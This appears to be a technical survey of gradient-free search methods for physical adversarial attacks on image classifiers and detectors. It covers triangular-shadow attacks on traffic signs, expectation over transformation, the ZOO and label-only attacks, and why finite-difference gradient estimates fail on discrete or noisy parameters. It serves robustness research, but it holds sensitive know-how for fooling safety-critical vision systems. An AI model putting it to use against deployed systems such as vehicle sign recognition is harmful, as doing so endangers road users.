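# Gradient-Free Search for Physical Adversarial Attacks with Discrete Parameters

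## Physical perturbations described by a few parameters

A physical adversarial attack changes a real scene so that a computer vision model makes a mistake. This change, called a physical perturbation, can be a sticker on a road sign, a pattern of infrared light or a shadow. The better-known digital attack edits an image file and can set every pixel separately. Many physical perturbations can vary far less, because a few numbers and choices, called the attack parameters, determine them completely. Researchers use such attacks to test how robust a model is. Much of the work is finding parameter settings that cause an error, using as few trials on the model as possible.

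### Models, errors and access

An image classifier is a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a confidence score for each class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. A traffic-sign classifier might return 0.92 for "speed limit 25", 0.05 for "speed limit 35" and small values for every other class. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with its own class scores, and keeps only the boxes whose highest score passes a threshold τ. Some systems locate and classify signs in one network, while others use a detector to find the signs and then pass each cropped sign to a classifier.

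In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that stays close to an original but changes the model's prediction. In a physical attack, "close" usually means that a person would still read the sign correctly, though they may well notice the shadow or sticker.

The attacker can have different goals. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label, a targeted attack at one particular wrong label, and a hiding attack at making the detector miss the object. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, write each goal as a loss that falls below zero when the attack succeeds. With *s* for the original class and *t* for the target class:

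- untargeted: $f_s(x) - \max_{i \neq s} f_i(x)$
- targeted: $\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x) - f_t(x)$
- hiding: $\max_i f_i(x) - \tau$

The first two are called margin losses, since they measure the lead that the attack still has to overcome.

What the attacker can learn about *f* matters as much as the goal. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients, which measure how fast each score changes as each pixel changes. With score-based black-box access, the attacker submits an image and gets back only the scores. With label-only access, also called "decision-based" access, the attacker gets back only the predicted label. If a trial shadow lowers the true class's score from 0.92 to 0.71, an attacker with score-based access can see the progress, but one with label-only access gets "speed limit 25" both times.

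Most of the attacks treated below assume score-based access, which may not be realistic. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), called label-only access the most practical threat model. Zimmer and colleagues justify score-based access by supposing that an attacker reaches a vehicle's classifier through something like a debug interface, which is a strong assumption. The objection matters much less for robustness tests, because people testing their own models already have the scores.

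### From parameters to a score

Between the attack parameters and the model's output stands a renderer, a function that draws the perturbation onto a digital image. Write *p* for the parameters, *x* for the clean image, *R* for the renderer and ℓ for the loss. The quantity that the attacker wants to make small is then

$$J(p) = \ell\big(f(R(x, p))\big).$$

Each evaluation has four steps: choose parameters *p*, draw the perturbation, submit the image, and turn the scores into one number, *J(p)*. The search uses only *p* and *J(p)*. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same chain for three-dimensional scenes, from a physical space of lights and materials through an image space to an output space.

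They also measured how much the success rate drops when an attacker changes physical parameters through a renderer instead of editing pixels directly. Given white-box access to AlexNet, an older image classifier, and a limit on how much any pixel could change, an attacker editing pixels succeeded on every test object. Changing only the illumination succeeded on about 30%, and changing only the material on about 19%. They attribute the drop to the renderer coupling pixels, since one physical parameter shifts many pixels at once and the attacker can't adjust each separately. These figures don't apply to shadows, because Zeng and colleagues required changes too faint to see, and shadow attacks have no such limit.

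The shadow makes a good running example because its renderer is so simple. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, studied triangular shadows on traffic signs. Three ingredients determine the picture:

- the corners of the triangle, $(m_1, n_1)$, $(m_2, n_2)$ and $(m_3, n_3)$, all integers, since they are pixel positions;
- a mask *M*, the set of pixels that belong to the sign, which keeps the shadow off the background;
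- a lightness factor *k*, usually between 0 and 1.

The renderer first converts the image to LAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A and B). It then goes through the pixels one at a time. For the pixel at position $(i, j)$, with *P* for the triangle,

$$L'_{ij} = \begin{cases} k \cdot L_{ij} & \text{if } (i,j) \text{ lies in both } P \text{ and } M,\\ L_{ij} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

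and A and B stay as they were. With *k* = 0.43, a shaded pixel of lightness 80 drops to 34.4, while its neighbour just outside the triangle stays at 80. A last step converts the image back to ordinary red, green and blue values.

The value 0.43 is the mean ratio of L in shaded areas to L in unshaded areas, which Zhong and colleagues measured in 400 photographs from a public shadow dataset. The mean ratios for A and B were 0.99 and 0.90, so the renderer simplifies real shadows slightly by ignoring the shift of about a tenth in B. In practice, *k* varies a good deal with the light source, the material and the camera. Zhong and colleagues fix it before the search begins, which leaves six integers to choose.

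Their loss is the confidence score of the true class, which is a slightly less reliable indicator of misclassification than the margin. With a score of 0.40, the true class is still predicted if two other classes score 0.30 each, but not if a single other class scores 0.60. They therefore check the predicted label as well as the score. They minimised the loss with a particle swarm, a population of candidate triangles that are each updated using the best positions the swarm has found so far, because gradients estimated from queries had proved unreliable.

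### Kinds of parameter, and how many candidates there are

Corner coordinates are only one kind of attack parameter, and the kind decides which search methods make sense.

| Type | Possible values | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | any real number in a range | the angle through which an object turns |
| Integer | whole numbers | the row of a shadow's corner |
| Boolean | on or off | one cell of a grid, covered or left open |
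| Categorical | a fixed list without an order | a sticker's colour: red, white or black |
| Mixed | several of the above together | a shadow with integer corners and a freely chosen *k* |

Unlike integer parameters such as a row number, categorical parameters such as color have no order. A program may store red, white and black as 1, 2 and 3, but white is not halfway between red and black, so a method that averages these codes will produce meaningless results.

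A parameter's type also depends partly on how the problem is written down. A real shadow can have its corner anywhere on the sign, and the corner's coordinates are integers only because the renderer works on a pixel grid. Zimmer and colleagues shine infrared light on a sign except for small squares, and they describe a perturbation as the set of those squares' grid positions. One could equally describe it with one Boolean parameter per grid cell and a cap on how many may be true.

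A perturbation with only a few parameters can still have many candidates. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, each corner of a triangle has 1,024 possible positions, so three corners give 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion, ordered triples. The order of the corners doesn't affect the triangle, and removing repeats leaves about 178 million. At 1,000 images a second, a tester could try them all in roughly two days, which is wasteful for one image but possible. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same search would take more than 600 years.

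The number of possible patterns grows even faster for on-off grids. One layout that Zimmer and colleagues illustrate divides a 224-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid. There are about 6 × 10³⁴ ways to switch on exactly 16 of its 1,024 cells. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A search of that size can test only a tiny fraction of the patterns, so its success depends on how well early results guide later trials.

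### From the image file to the camera

Parameters that fool the model on a rendered image may fail on real camera images, because the distance, angle and lighting differ, the sensor adds noise, and printing changes the colours slightly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) adds occlusion and deformation to these causes. For a shadow, the real *k* may also differ from the one in the renderer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recounts that early adversarial images were so fragile that some researchers concluded physical attacks were not feasible.

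The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker chooses a distribution *T* of random image changes that imitate the camera and the surroundings, and then scores each candidate by its average result over those changes:

$$J_{\text{EOT}}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell\big(f(t(R(x,p)))\big)\big].$$

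This average can't be computed exactly, so attackers estimate it from samples. Zhong and colleagues take the mean over the original and ten transformed copies. Their transformations include lowering the resolution, changing the brightness and perspective, adding motion blur, and randomizing *k*.

In a hypothetical case, candidate A lowers the true-class score to 0.05 on the original image, but the score is 0.90 on each of ten altered copies. Candidate B gives 0.30 on all eleven images. A search on the original image alone would select A, but a search using EOT would select B because its average score is 0.30, compared with about 0.82 for A.

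Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 3D-printed objects. They optimised the surface pattern of a turtle so that a classifier would label it "rifle", then photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in 2. The attack was less successful on a printed baseball, which received the target label in 59 photographs and a correct one in 10. The researchers had white-box access and used exact gradients, but EOT requires neither. It changes only the objective value used in the search, so gradient-free methods can use it too.

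Scoring each candidate on eleven images takes eleven queries instead of one. The average is also noisy, since a second random sample of transformations will give the same candidate a slightly different score. A wider distribution makes the problem harder, because Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to stay adversarial under more kinds of change. Zimmer and colleagues model only effects with a justified range, such as rotations of up to 6 degrees either way and lightness changes of up to 20%, because overly complex transformations made it difficult for the search to converge. EOT offers no guarantee about conditions outside the chosen distribution.

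### Counting successes and queries

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal within its budget. For a test set *S*,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of cases in } S \text{ where the attack succeeds}}{|S|}.$$

Studies apply this formula to different sets of images. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses only images that the model classifies correctly, while Zhong and colleagues divide by all the samples in their test set. If a test set includes images that the model already misclassifies, some of the counted successes may not be caused by the attack.

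Physical tests measure success over a different unit, such as the video frame. Zhong and colleagues film a sign as the camera approaches and count the share of frames that the model misclassifies. A 95% success rate in one video is evidence about one sign on one occasion, rather than about the hundreds or thousands of separate images in a test set. A review of attacks on camera surveillance, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), recommends that attack papers also report how long an effect persists and how it varies across sensors.

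A query is one submission of an image to the model, and the query count is the number of submissions an attack makes. This count can exceed the number of iterations because, as Fu and colleagues point out, producing a single new candidate may itself take several queries. Zhong and colleagues report the mean number of queries at the moment of success, which excludes failed attempts. If an attack succeeds on 90 images after 100 queries each and fails on 10 after using its full budget of 1,000, the mean is 100 over successes and 190 over all images. Query counts for different attacks are therefore comparable only if the means are calculated in the same way.

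### What "zeroth-order" means

The most confusing term is "zeroth-order", which has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, it describes any optimisation method that uses function values but no derivatives, which includes every method an attacker could run with score-based access. Fu and colleagues use this sense, and group both gradient-estimating and random-search attacks under "ZOO", for zeroth-order optimisation. (ZOO is also the name of a 2017 attack that estimates gradients.) *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term only for methods that estimate a gradient from function values, turn the estimate into a direction and take a step. It places particle swarms in a separate class.

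The narrow sense is more useful here because estimated gradients can fail on discrete parameters in ways that comparing scores does not. Below, zeroth-order gradient estimation means approximating a gradient from differences between function values, and direct search means comparing candidates by their scores without using a gradient. Liu and colleagues reserve "direct search" for older techniques such as the Nelder–Mead simplex method, but here it also includes particle swarms and random search.

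## Estimating a gradient from model queries

Zeroth-order gradient estimation lets an attacker who sees only the model's scores run gradient descent. In each round, the attacker queries the model at a few points near the current parameters, estimates the gradient from the differences between the resulting losses, and moves the parameters a short way against that estimate.

### One coordinate at a time

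The simplest estimate nudges a single parameter up and then down. With $e_i$ for the vector that has a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else, the central difference is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(p + h e_i) - J(p - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

The step size *h* is the size of the nudge. It differs from the learning rate η, which sets how far the parameters move in the update, $p \leftarrow p - \eta\,\hat g$.

In an invented example, a model gives the true class a score of 0.712 when a shadow's lightness factor *k* is 0.44, and 0.698 when *k* is 0.42. With *h* = 0.01 around *k* = 0.43, the estimated gradient is (0.712 − 0.698)/0.02 = 0.7. A darker shadow therefore lowers the true class's score, and a descent step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves *k* from 0.43 to 0.395.

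If *J* is smooth enough, the error of the central difference shrinks in proportion to *h*², because the second-order terms of the two Taylor expansions cancel in the subtraction. Halving *h* therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. The forward difference, which compares $J(p + h e_i)$ with $J(p)$, needs fewer queries because it can reuse $J(p)$ for every coordinate, but its error shrinks only in proportion to *h*. In practice *h* can't be arbitrarily small because, as Liu and colleagues point out, noise in the system then dominates the difference.

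A full gradient over *d* parameters takes 2*d* queries with central differences and *d* + 1 with forward ones.

### Random directions

The other common estimator moves all the parameters at once. It draws a random direction *u*, usually with independent standard Gaussian entries, measures the slope along it, and multiplies the slope by the direction:

$$\hat g = \frac{J(p + hu) - J(p)}{h}\,u.$$

Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1) and the first draw is *u* = (1, 1). The slope along *u* is 4, so the estimate is 4*u* = (4, 4). A second draw of *u* = (1, −1) has slope 2, so the estimate is 2*u* = (2, −2). Both estimates are poor, but their average is exactly (3, 1). In practice, two draws rarely average to the exact gradient, but the average over many draws is close to it if *h* is small.

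For a fixed *h*, the gradient estimate converges to the gradient of a smoothed version of *J*, $J_h(p) = \mathbb{E}_u[J(p + hu)]$, which replaces each value of *J* with an average over nearby points.

Using random directions adds variance to the gradient estimate. If *J* is close to linear around *p*, averaging *q* Gaussian directions leaves a mean squared error of (*d* + 1)/*q* times the squared length of the gradient. Shrinking *h* doesn't remove this error, since it comes from the choice of directions. Liu and colleagues give the same scaling and add that coordinate differences are more accurate once the number of directions reaches *d*. With six parameters, there is little reason to use random directions.

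### What the convergence guarantees assume

The usual theorems require the gradient of *J* to exist and to change gradually. Formally, it must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant *L* and any two points *p* and *p′*,

$$\|\nabla J(p) - \nabla J(p')\| \le L\,\|p - p'\|.$$

Under this condition, the random-direction method reaches a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most ε² within a number of iterations proportional to *d*/ε². *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le et al., 2018) extends that bound to losses that the attacker can measure only approximately. For a function with kinks but a bounded slope, it gives a bound proportional to *d*²/ε³.

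These theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the slope is close to zero, and the model may still classify the sign correctly there. For a physical perturbation, *J* includes the renderer, so the renderer has to be smooth too. It is fairly smooth in *k*, but not in the position of a triangle's corner on a pixel grid, because each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it.

### The ZOO attack

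Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied coordinate differences to whole images. There is no renderer in their attack, and the parameters are the pixel values of the altered image *x′*. For an untargeted attack, with the settings they normally used, they minimised

$$\|x' - x\|^2 + c\,\max\Big\{\log f_s(x') - \max_{i \ne s}\log f_i(x'),\; 0\Big\}.$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls to zero once another class scores as high as the true class *s*. The constant *c* sets their relative weight. They adapted this loss from a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, and found the logarithms essential because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all of the score. If the runner-up's score rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the difference between the top two scores barely changes, but the difference between their logarithms shrinks by about 0.69.

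They set *h* to 0.0001. Estimating the full gradient would have taken far too many queries, so in each iteration they picked 128 pixel values at random, estimated their slopes and updated only those, using Adam, a standard rule that adapts the learning rate for each coordinate. They also tried Newton's method, which needs curvature as well as slope. Estimating the curvature reuses the same two queries and adds only one, at the current point, but Adam was usually faster.

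For large images they had three further ways to save queries:

- They searched for a 32-by-32 colour pattern and enlarged it to cover the image.
- If progress stalled, they moved to a finer pattern, of 64 by 64 and later 128 by 128.
- On the finer patterns they sampled more often from regions that had already changed a lot, since these tended to lie near the main object.

On two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), the attack nearly matched the white-box original. It did far better than substitute-model attacks, in which the attacker trains a copy of the model and attacks the copy using exact gradients.

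| Success rate | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Best substitute-model attack | 40.6% | 26.7% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

The larger test used 150 photographs from ImageNet and the classifier Inception-v3. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, with changes about three times as large as those the white-box attack needed. Each attack could run for up to 1,500 iterations, or roughly 384,000 queries at two per pixel value. NIST reports that more recent black-box attacks need fewer than 1,000.

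A single hard case took even more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to get the model to classify it as a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries by the same calculation. Without the move to finer patterns it failed, and without the weighted sampling it took about 2,200 more iterations.

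Chen and colleagues encountered a problem in their MNIST runs that matters for discrete parameters. They had first passed each pixel value through a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, and the estimated gradients vanished near those values because the two losses were too close for the computer's numerical precision to separate. They dropped this step for MNIST, where many pixels are at those extremes.

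### When the model returns only a label

With label-only access, two nearby queries nearly always return the same label, so the difference between them is zero. Cheng and colleagues instead minimise *g*(θ), the distance from the original image to the point where the label changes along a direction θ in image space. If that distance is 4.0 in one direction and 3.9 in a slightly different one, the second direction is better, and label queries alone can establish this.

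They measure *g*(θ) by stepping outwards until the label flips and then halving the interval around the flip until it is short enough. The random-direction estimator then works as before, with *g* in place of *J*. They used *h* = 0.005 and averaged 20 directions, because the estimate from a single direction was very noisy. This takes many model queries, since each gradient estimate needs 21 searches, one for each direction and one for the current point.

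The main competing method in 2018 was a random walk along the decision boundary. On a set of 100 MNIST images, Cheng and colleagues reduced the average size of the change to 1.05 with about 52,000 queries, while the random walk was still at 1.11 after 143,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, the random walk produced slightly smaller changes (0.221 against 0.237) when each method used around 140,000 queries.

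The method also worked against gradient-boosted decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient even with full access to the model. The distance *g* is usually continuous even when the classifier isn't. But the attacker must be able to increase the perturbation gradually, which suits pixel noise much better than a grid cell that is either on or off.

### Gradient estimation as policy optimisation

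Since then, researchers have mostly tried to get more out of each query by reducing the variance of the estimates. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this using reinforcement learning, in which training shifts a policy, a rule for choosing actions at random, towards actions with better rewards.

Let the policy take one action, which is to draw a candidate *x* from a Gaussian distribution centred on *p* with standard deviation *h*, and let the reward be −*J*(*x*). The expected loss of this policy is exactly the smoothed objective $J_h(p)$. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992, estimates its gradient from *K* samples as

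$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{x_k - p}{h^2}\,\big(J(x_k) - b\big),$$

where *b* is a baseline, a number subtracted to reduce variance. Writing $x_k = p + hu_k$ and choosing *b* = *J*(*p*) turns this into the random-direction estimator, averaged over *K* directions. So subtracting *J*(*p*) there is one choice of baseline among many. Any *b* that doesn't depend on the sampled candidates leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the random directions average to zero, but a poor choice makes the individual estimates much noisier. With losses near 0.9, *h* = 0.01 and no baseline at all, each estimate would be about 90 times a random vector.

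Qiu and colleagues' method, ZoAR, replaces *J*(*p*) with the average loss over recent queries and reuses those queries in the gradient estimate. With ZO-AdaMM, an Adam-like update rule, ZoAR cut the mean number of iterations to the first success in an attack on an MNIST classifier from 6,530 to 1,100, a 5.92-fold speed-up. With R-AdaZO, a newer rule that already reduces variance, the speed-up was 2.72-fold. Replacing *J*(*p*) alone roughly halved the number of iterations under ZO-AdaMM, so most of the 5.92-fold speed-up came from reusing queries.

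The attack test was small, with a two-layer target network and averages over five runs. Each estimate used two queries, and the step size was 0.5. Qiu and colleagues count iterations rather than queries, but this probably doesn't favor ZoAR, since the standard estimator also needs the loss at the current point. Reused queries also introduce a bias because they were made around earlier values of *p*, and this bias can grow as the parameters move. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) takes the same approach to curvature estimates and reports a speed-up of about four times, again measured in iterations against an MNIST network. Neither result involves a renderer or a physical parameter. The policy view may still be useful for physical attacks, since a policy can also choose between on and off, which is one way to smooth over Boolean choices.

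### Query cost and the number of parameters

Physical perturbations have so few parameters that estimating a gradient seems to take far fewer queries. The table gives the number of queries needed for a full central-difference gradient and the error of an estimate from 20 random directions, using the (*d* + 1)/*q* rule above.

| Parameters | *d* | Queries for a full gradient | Squared error with 20 random directions (squared gradient length = 1) |
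| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three corners of a triangle | 6 | 12 | 0.35 |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 6,144 | 154 |
| 64 × 64 colour image | 12,288 | 24,576 | 614 |
| 299 × 299 colour image | 268,203 | 536,406 | 13,410 |

With 1,000 queries, an attacker can estimate 83 full gradients over the corners of a triangle, but only about a sixth of one gradient over a 32-by-32 colour image. Even if every evaluation averages over eleven transformed images, as in the shadow attack, a gradient for the triangle takes only 132 queries.

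Using random directions doesn't remove the dependence on *d*. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks software that reads text from images, uses an estimator that takes 2*q* queries per step regardless of page size. But with *q* fixed, the estimates get worse as *d* grows, so the attacker has to take more, smaller steps. *Position* (2026), which argues for wider use of zeroth-order methods in deep learning, describes even whole images as relatively low-dimensional, with variance and the number of queries largely under control. By that standard, estimating a gradient over six coordinates should be trivial.

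### Scene parameters behind a renderer

Zeng and colleagues had tried something close to this in 2017. Besides their white-box experiments, they ran ZOO on scenes drawn by Blender, an open-source 3D program that produces realistic images but no gradients. Each scene contained one object and had 14 adjustable parameters: five for the lighting (the strength of the ambient light, and the strength and position of a point light) and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. All vary continuously, which should favour gradient estimation.

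They used central differences with *h* = 0.0001 and the Adam update, and added a penalty to the loss for visible changes. They attacked 102 images, two from each of 51 object classes, and deliberately chose those that the model classified correctly with the most confidence. Against AlexNet, the scene attack succeeded on 14 of the 102 images within 500 steps, and the pixel attack on 99. Against ResNet-34, a deeper network, the scene attack succeeded on 6 images within 200 steps, and the pixel attack on all 102. In a separate test on a model that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, the scene attack succeeded on 22 of 100 images within 500 steps, and the pixel attack on 66.

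A pixel attack may update many more coordinates per step than the scene attack, so the same number of steps can take different numbers of queries. But the scene attack did not lack gradient information. Estimating a full gradient over its 14 parameters takes 28 queries, so 500 steps use at most 14,000, a small fraction of the number ZOO used on one ImageNet photograph.

The estimates probably don't account for the whole gap. In the white-box experiments, which used a different renderer, changes to lighting or material also did much worse than changes to pixels, even with exact gradients. Fourteen parameters and a penalty on visible change, which shadow attacks don't have, may leave few settings that fool the model.

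The parameters also interacted. Zeng and colleagues switched the four parameter groups on and off in every combination for a few successful attacks. In one case the groups' effects were roughly additive. In another, rotation had little effect alone but a large one when the colour also changed, which an attacker testing one group at a time would have missed. They thought a stronger optimiser might find more adversarial scenes, but they didn't run a direct search on the same images, so their results don't show how many of the failures were caused by gradient estimation.

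## Why gradient estimates fail on discrete and noisy physical inputs

The scene parameters in those experiments all varied continuously, but the corners of a shadow have whole-number coordinates. When Zhong and colleagues tried ZOO on these coordinates, the estimated gradients vanished or exploded. They suggest this happened because the coordinates are discrete and because the renderer darkens a pixel only if it passes a Boolean test for being inside the shadow.

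They introduce both causes with the word "probably", and their paper doesn't confirm or rule out either. They give no gradient values, success rates or query counts for ZOO, and they don't state the step size *h*. Their ablation experiments, which change one part of the attack at a time, vary only the number of shadow edges and the number of restarts. No run separates the effect of the rounding from that of the Boolean test, but a small worked example shows how either could produce the symptoms.

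### A corner that crosses a pixel boundary

Suppose the renderer rounds each corner coordinate to the nearest whole number. The true class scores 0.90 with one corner at column 20 and 0.86 with that corner at column 21. If an attacker moves the corner gradually from 20 to 21, the score stays at 0.90 until 20.5 and then drops straight to 0.86.

A central difference with *h* = 0.0001, the standard value in ZOO, compares two positions 0.0002 of a column apart. Both nearly always round to the same column, so the renderer draws the same image twice and the estimate is exactly 0. If the rounding boundary falls between them, the estimate is (0.86 − 0.90)/0.0002 = −200.

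For a position picked at random between columns 20 and 21, the chance of straddling the boundary is 2*h*. Write Δ for the jump in the score, here −0.04. The estimate is Δ/2*h* with probability 2*h* and 0 otherwise, so for any *h* up to half a column

$$\text{mean} = \Delta, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = |\Delta|\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2h} - 1}.$$

| *h* (columns) | Chance of a non-zero estimate | Value when non-zero | Mean | Standard deviation |
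| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | −200 | −0.04 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 2% | −2 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 20% | −0.2 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 100% | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |

Vanishing and exploding gradients are therefore the same effect. The gradient estimate is correct on average at every step size, but at *h* = 0.0001 its standard deviation is about 70 times the quantity it estimates. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.04, the size of the jump, would take about 5,000 estimates, or 10,000 queries, for one of the six coordinates.

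The problem is worse in a real search, because its positions aren't random. If the search starts from whole-number corners, every boundary is half a pixel away. All six estimates are then 0, so the update moves nothing and the next round repeats the first. If the search does hit a boundary, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 turns an estimate of −200 into a jump of ten columns. The Adam rule in ZOO can't fix the zero estimates, but it would limit that jump, because it divides each estimate by a running measure of the estimates' size. With its usual settings, one spike after a long run of zeros moves the corner by about three times the learning rate in that step, however tall the spike is.

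A step of about one pixel avoids the problem. With *h* = 0.5, the two positions always round to neighbouring columns and the estimate is always −0.04. But the estimate is coarse. With *h* = 1, for example, the central difference compares the columns on either side of the current one. If the score is 0.90 now and 0.86 at both neighbours, the estimate is 0, although moving either way would help. Each parameter also needs its own step size, because half a unit is a small move for a corner but covers half the usual range of the lightness factor *k*.

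### The inside-or-outside test

Suppose the renderer keeps fractional corner coordinates and darkens every pixel whose centre lies inside the triangle. The score still changes in jumps, because the image changes only when an edge passes over a pixel's centre, but the jumps are smaller and more numerous. If moving the corner by one column carries the edges over 20 pixel centres, one after another, the drop of 0.04 might split into 20 drops of 0.002.

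With *h* = 0.0001, the estimate is then 0 about 99.6% of the time and −10 otherwise. Its mean is still −0.04, but its standard deviation falls from 2.8 to 0.63. So the Boolean test alone makes the gradient vanish almost everywhere, and rounding the coordinates makes the estimates more erratic. Running the same attack with and without rounding, at several step sizes, would measure the two effects separately. A larger step might remove most of the problem in both cases.

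*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) attacks a classifier that first compresses every image as a JPEG. Exact gradients are no use here because JPEG compression involves rounding. The attack instead uses SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates gradients by moving every pixel up or down at random by the same amount. It reduced the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% without changing any pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255, so rounding by itself doesn't defeat gradient estimation. However, an image has many thousands of pixel values, and changing them all at once crosses many rounding thresholds, so the individual jumps tend to average out. They are less likely to do so for a triangle, which has only six coordinates.

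The mask makes the gradient estimate vanish when the triangle lies entirely off the sign. The renderer then darkens nothing, and a larger step may not help, because moving a corner by several pixels may still darken nothing. The score is flat in this region, and an attacker can only escape it by trying a shadow somewhere else.

### Switches that only work together

The smallest possible change to a Boolean parameter is a complete flip. An attacker can still build something like a gradient by flipping each parameter in turn and recording the change in the score. This works well if the effects are additive, because the attacker can then keep all the flips that lowered the score.

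The effects may not add up. Take two grid cells, each on or off, and a classifier with two classes. Its scores for the true class are:

| | Second cell off | Second cell on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First cell off** | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| **First cell on** | 0.82 | 0.30 |

Starting with both cells off, switching on the first raises the score by 0.02 and switching on the second raises it by 0.03. Both look harmful to the attack, and adding the two effects predicts 0.85 for the pair. The actual score is 0.30, and the model misclassifies the image. With *a* and *b* equal to 1 for a cell that is on and 0 for one that is off, the four scores fit

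$$J(a, b) = 0.80 + 0.02a + 0.03b - 0.55ab.$$

The last term, the interaction, is by far the largest, but it is 0 whenever either cell is off, so single flips from the starting point can't reveal it. Rotation and colour interacted in much the same way in one of Zeng and colleagues' scenes.

A direct search that changes one cell at a time and keeps only improvements would also stop at 0.80, so the failure isn't peculiar to gradients. Changing several cells together helps, but the number of combinations a systematic search must test rises fast. A grid of 1,024 cells has 1,024 single flips but 523,776 pairs.

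### Noise in the scores

So far the same parameters have always produced the same score. In a physical test they don't, because the camera adds noise and the light changes. A short calculation shows how much the warning from Liu and colleagues about small steps matters here. Suppose each score carries independent random noise with standard deviation *s*. The difference between two scores then has a noise of *s*√2, and dividing by 2*h* gives

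$$\text{error of the central difference} = \frac{s}{h\sqrt{2}}.$$

With *s* = 0.01 and *h* = 0.0001, the error is about 71. In the earlier example with the lightness factor *k*, the gradient was 0.7, so the error would be about a hundred times larger than the gradient. Repeating each query *r* times and averaging divides the error by √*r*. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient would take about a million repeats at each of the two points.

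Enlarging *h* is much cheaper. At *h* = 0.05 the same noise produces an error of only 0.14, but the error from the function's curvature grows with *h*². If the noise never exceeds σ and the third derivative never exceeds *B*, the total error is at most *Bh*²/6 + σ/*h*. This is smallest at

$$h = \sqrt[3]{\frac{3\sigma}{B}},$$

which is the rule that *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) uses for central differences, with the standard deviation of the noise as σ and a separate step for each coordinate. For σ = 0.01 and *B* = 10, the best step is about 0.14. A step of 0.0001 would be right only if the scores were accurate to about 3 parts in a trillion.

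An attacker rarely knows *B*. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) chooses the step size without it, using a bisection search that stops when the curvature error and the noise error balance. The search still requires the noise level, which a tester can estimate by submitting the same scene several times. Neither rule applies to the corner of a shadow, because a function that changes in jumps has no third derivative to bound.

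The averages in expectation over transformation (EOT) are noisy too. If the scores of the ten transformed copies in the shadow attack have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over all eleven images has a standard deviation of about 0.029. A central difference with *h* = 0.5 for the corner between columns 20 and 21 would then have an error of about 0.041, as large as the 0.04 jump it is meant to measure.

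This noise also affects direct search. If the noise is Gaussian, a single comparison of the two columns picks the wrong one about one time in six. But direct search never divides the noise by a small number, so its mistakes don't produce very large steps. When the images are digital, an attacker can use the same ten transformations for both candidates, which cancels much of the noise for either method.

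### Rounded scores and changing light

Rounding the model's output has the same effect as rounding the attacker's input. Suppose an interface reports scores to two decimal places, and the true gradient for *k* is again 0.7. With *h* = 0.0001, the two scores differ by 0.00014. In about 98.6% of cases they round to the same value and the estimate is 0. In the remaining 1.4% they round to values 0.01 apart and the estimate is 50, so the mean estimate is still 0.7.

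Repeating the queries doesn't help here because the same image always gets the same rounded score, but using a larger step does. With *h* = 0.01, the estimate is either 0.5 or 1.0. With *h* = 0.05, the scores differ by about 0.07, which is large enough that rounding has little effect.

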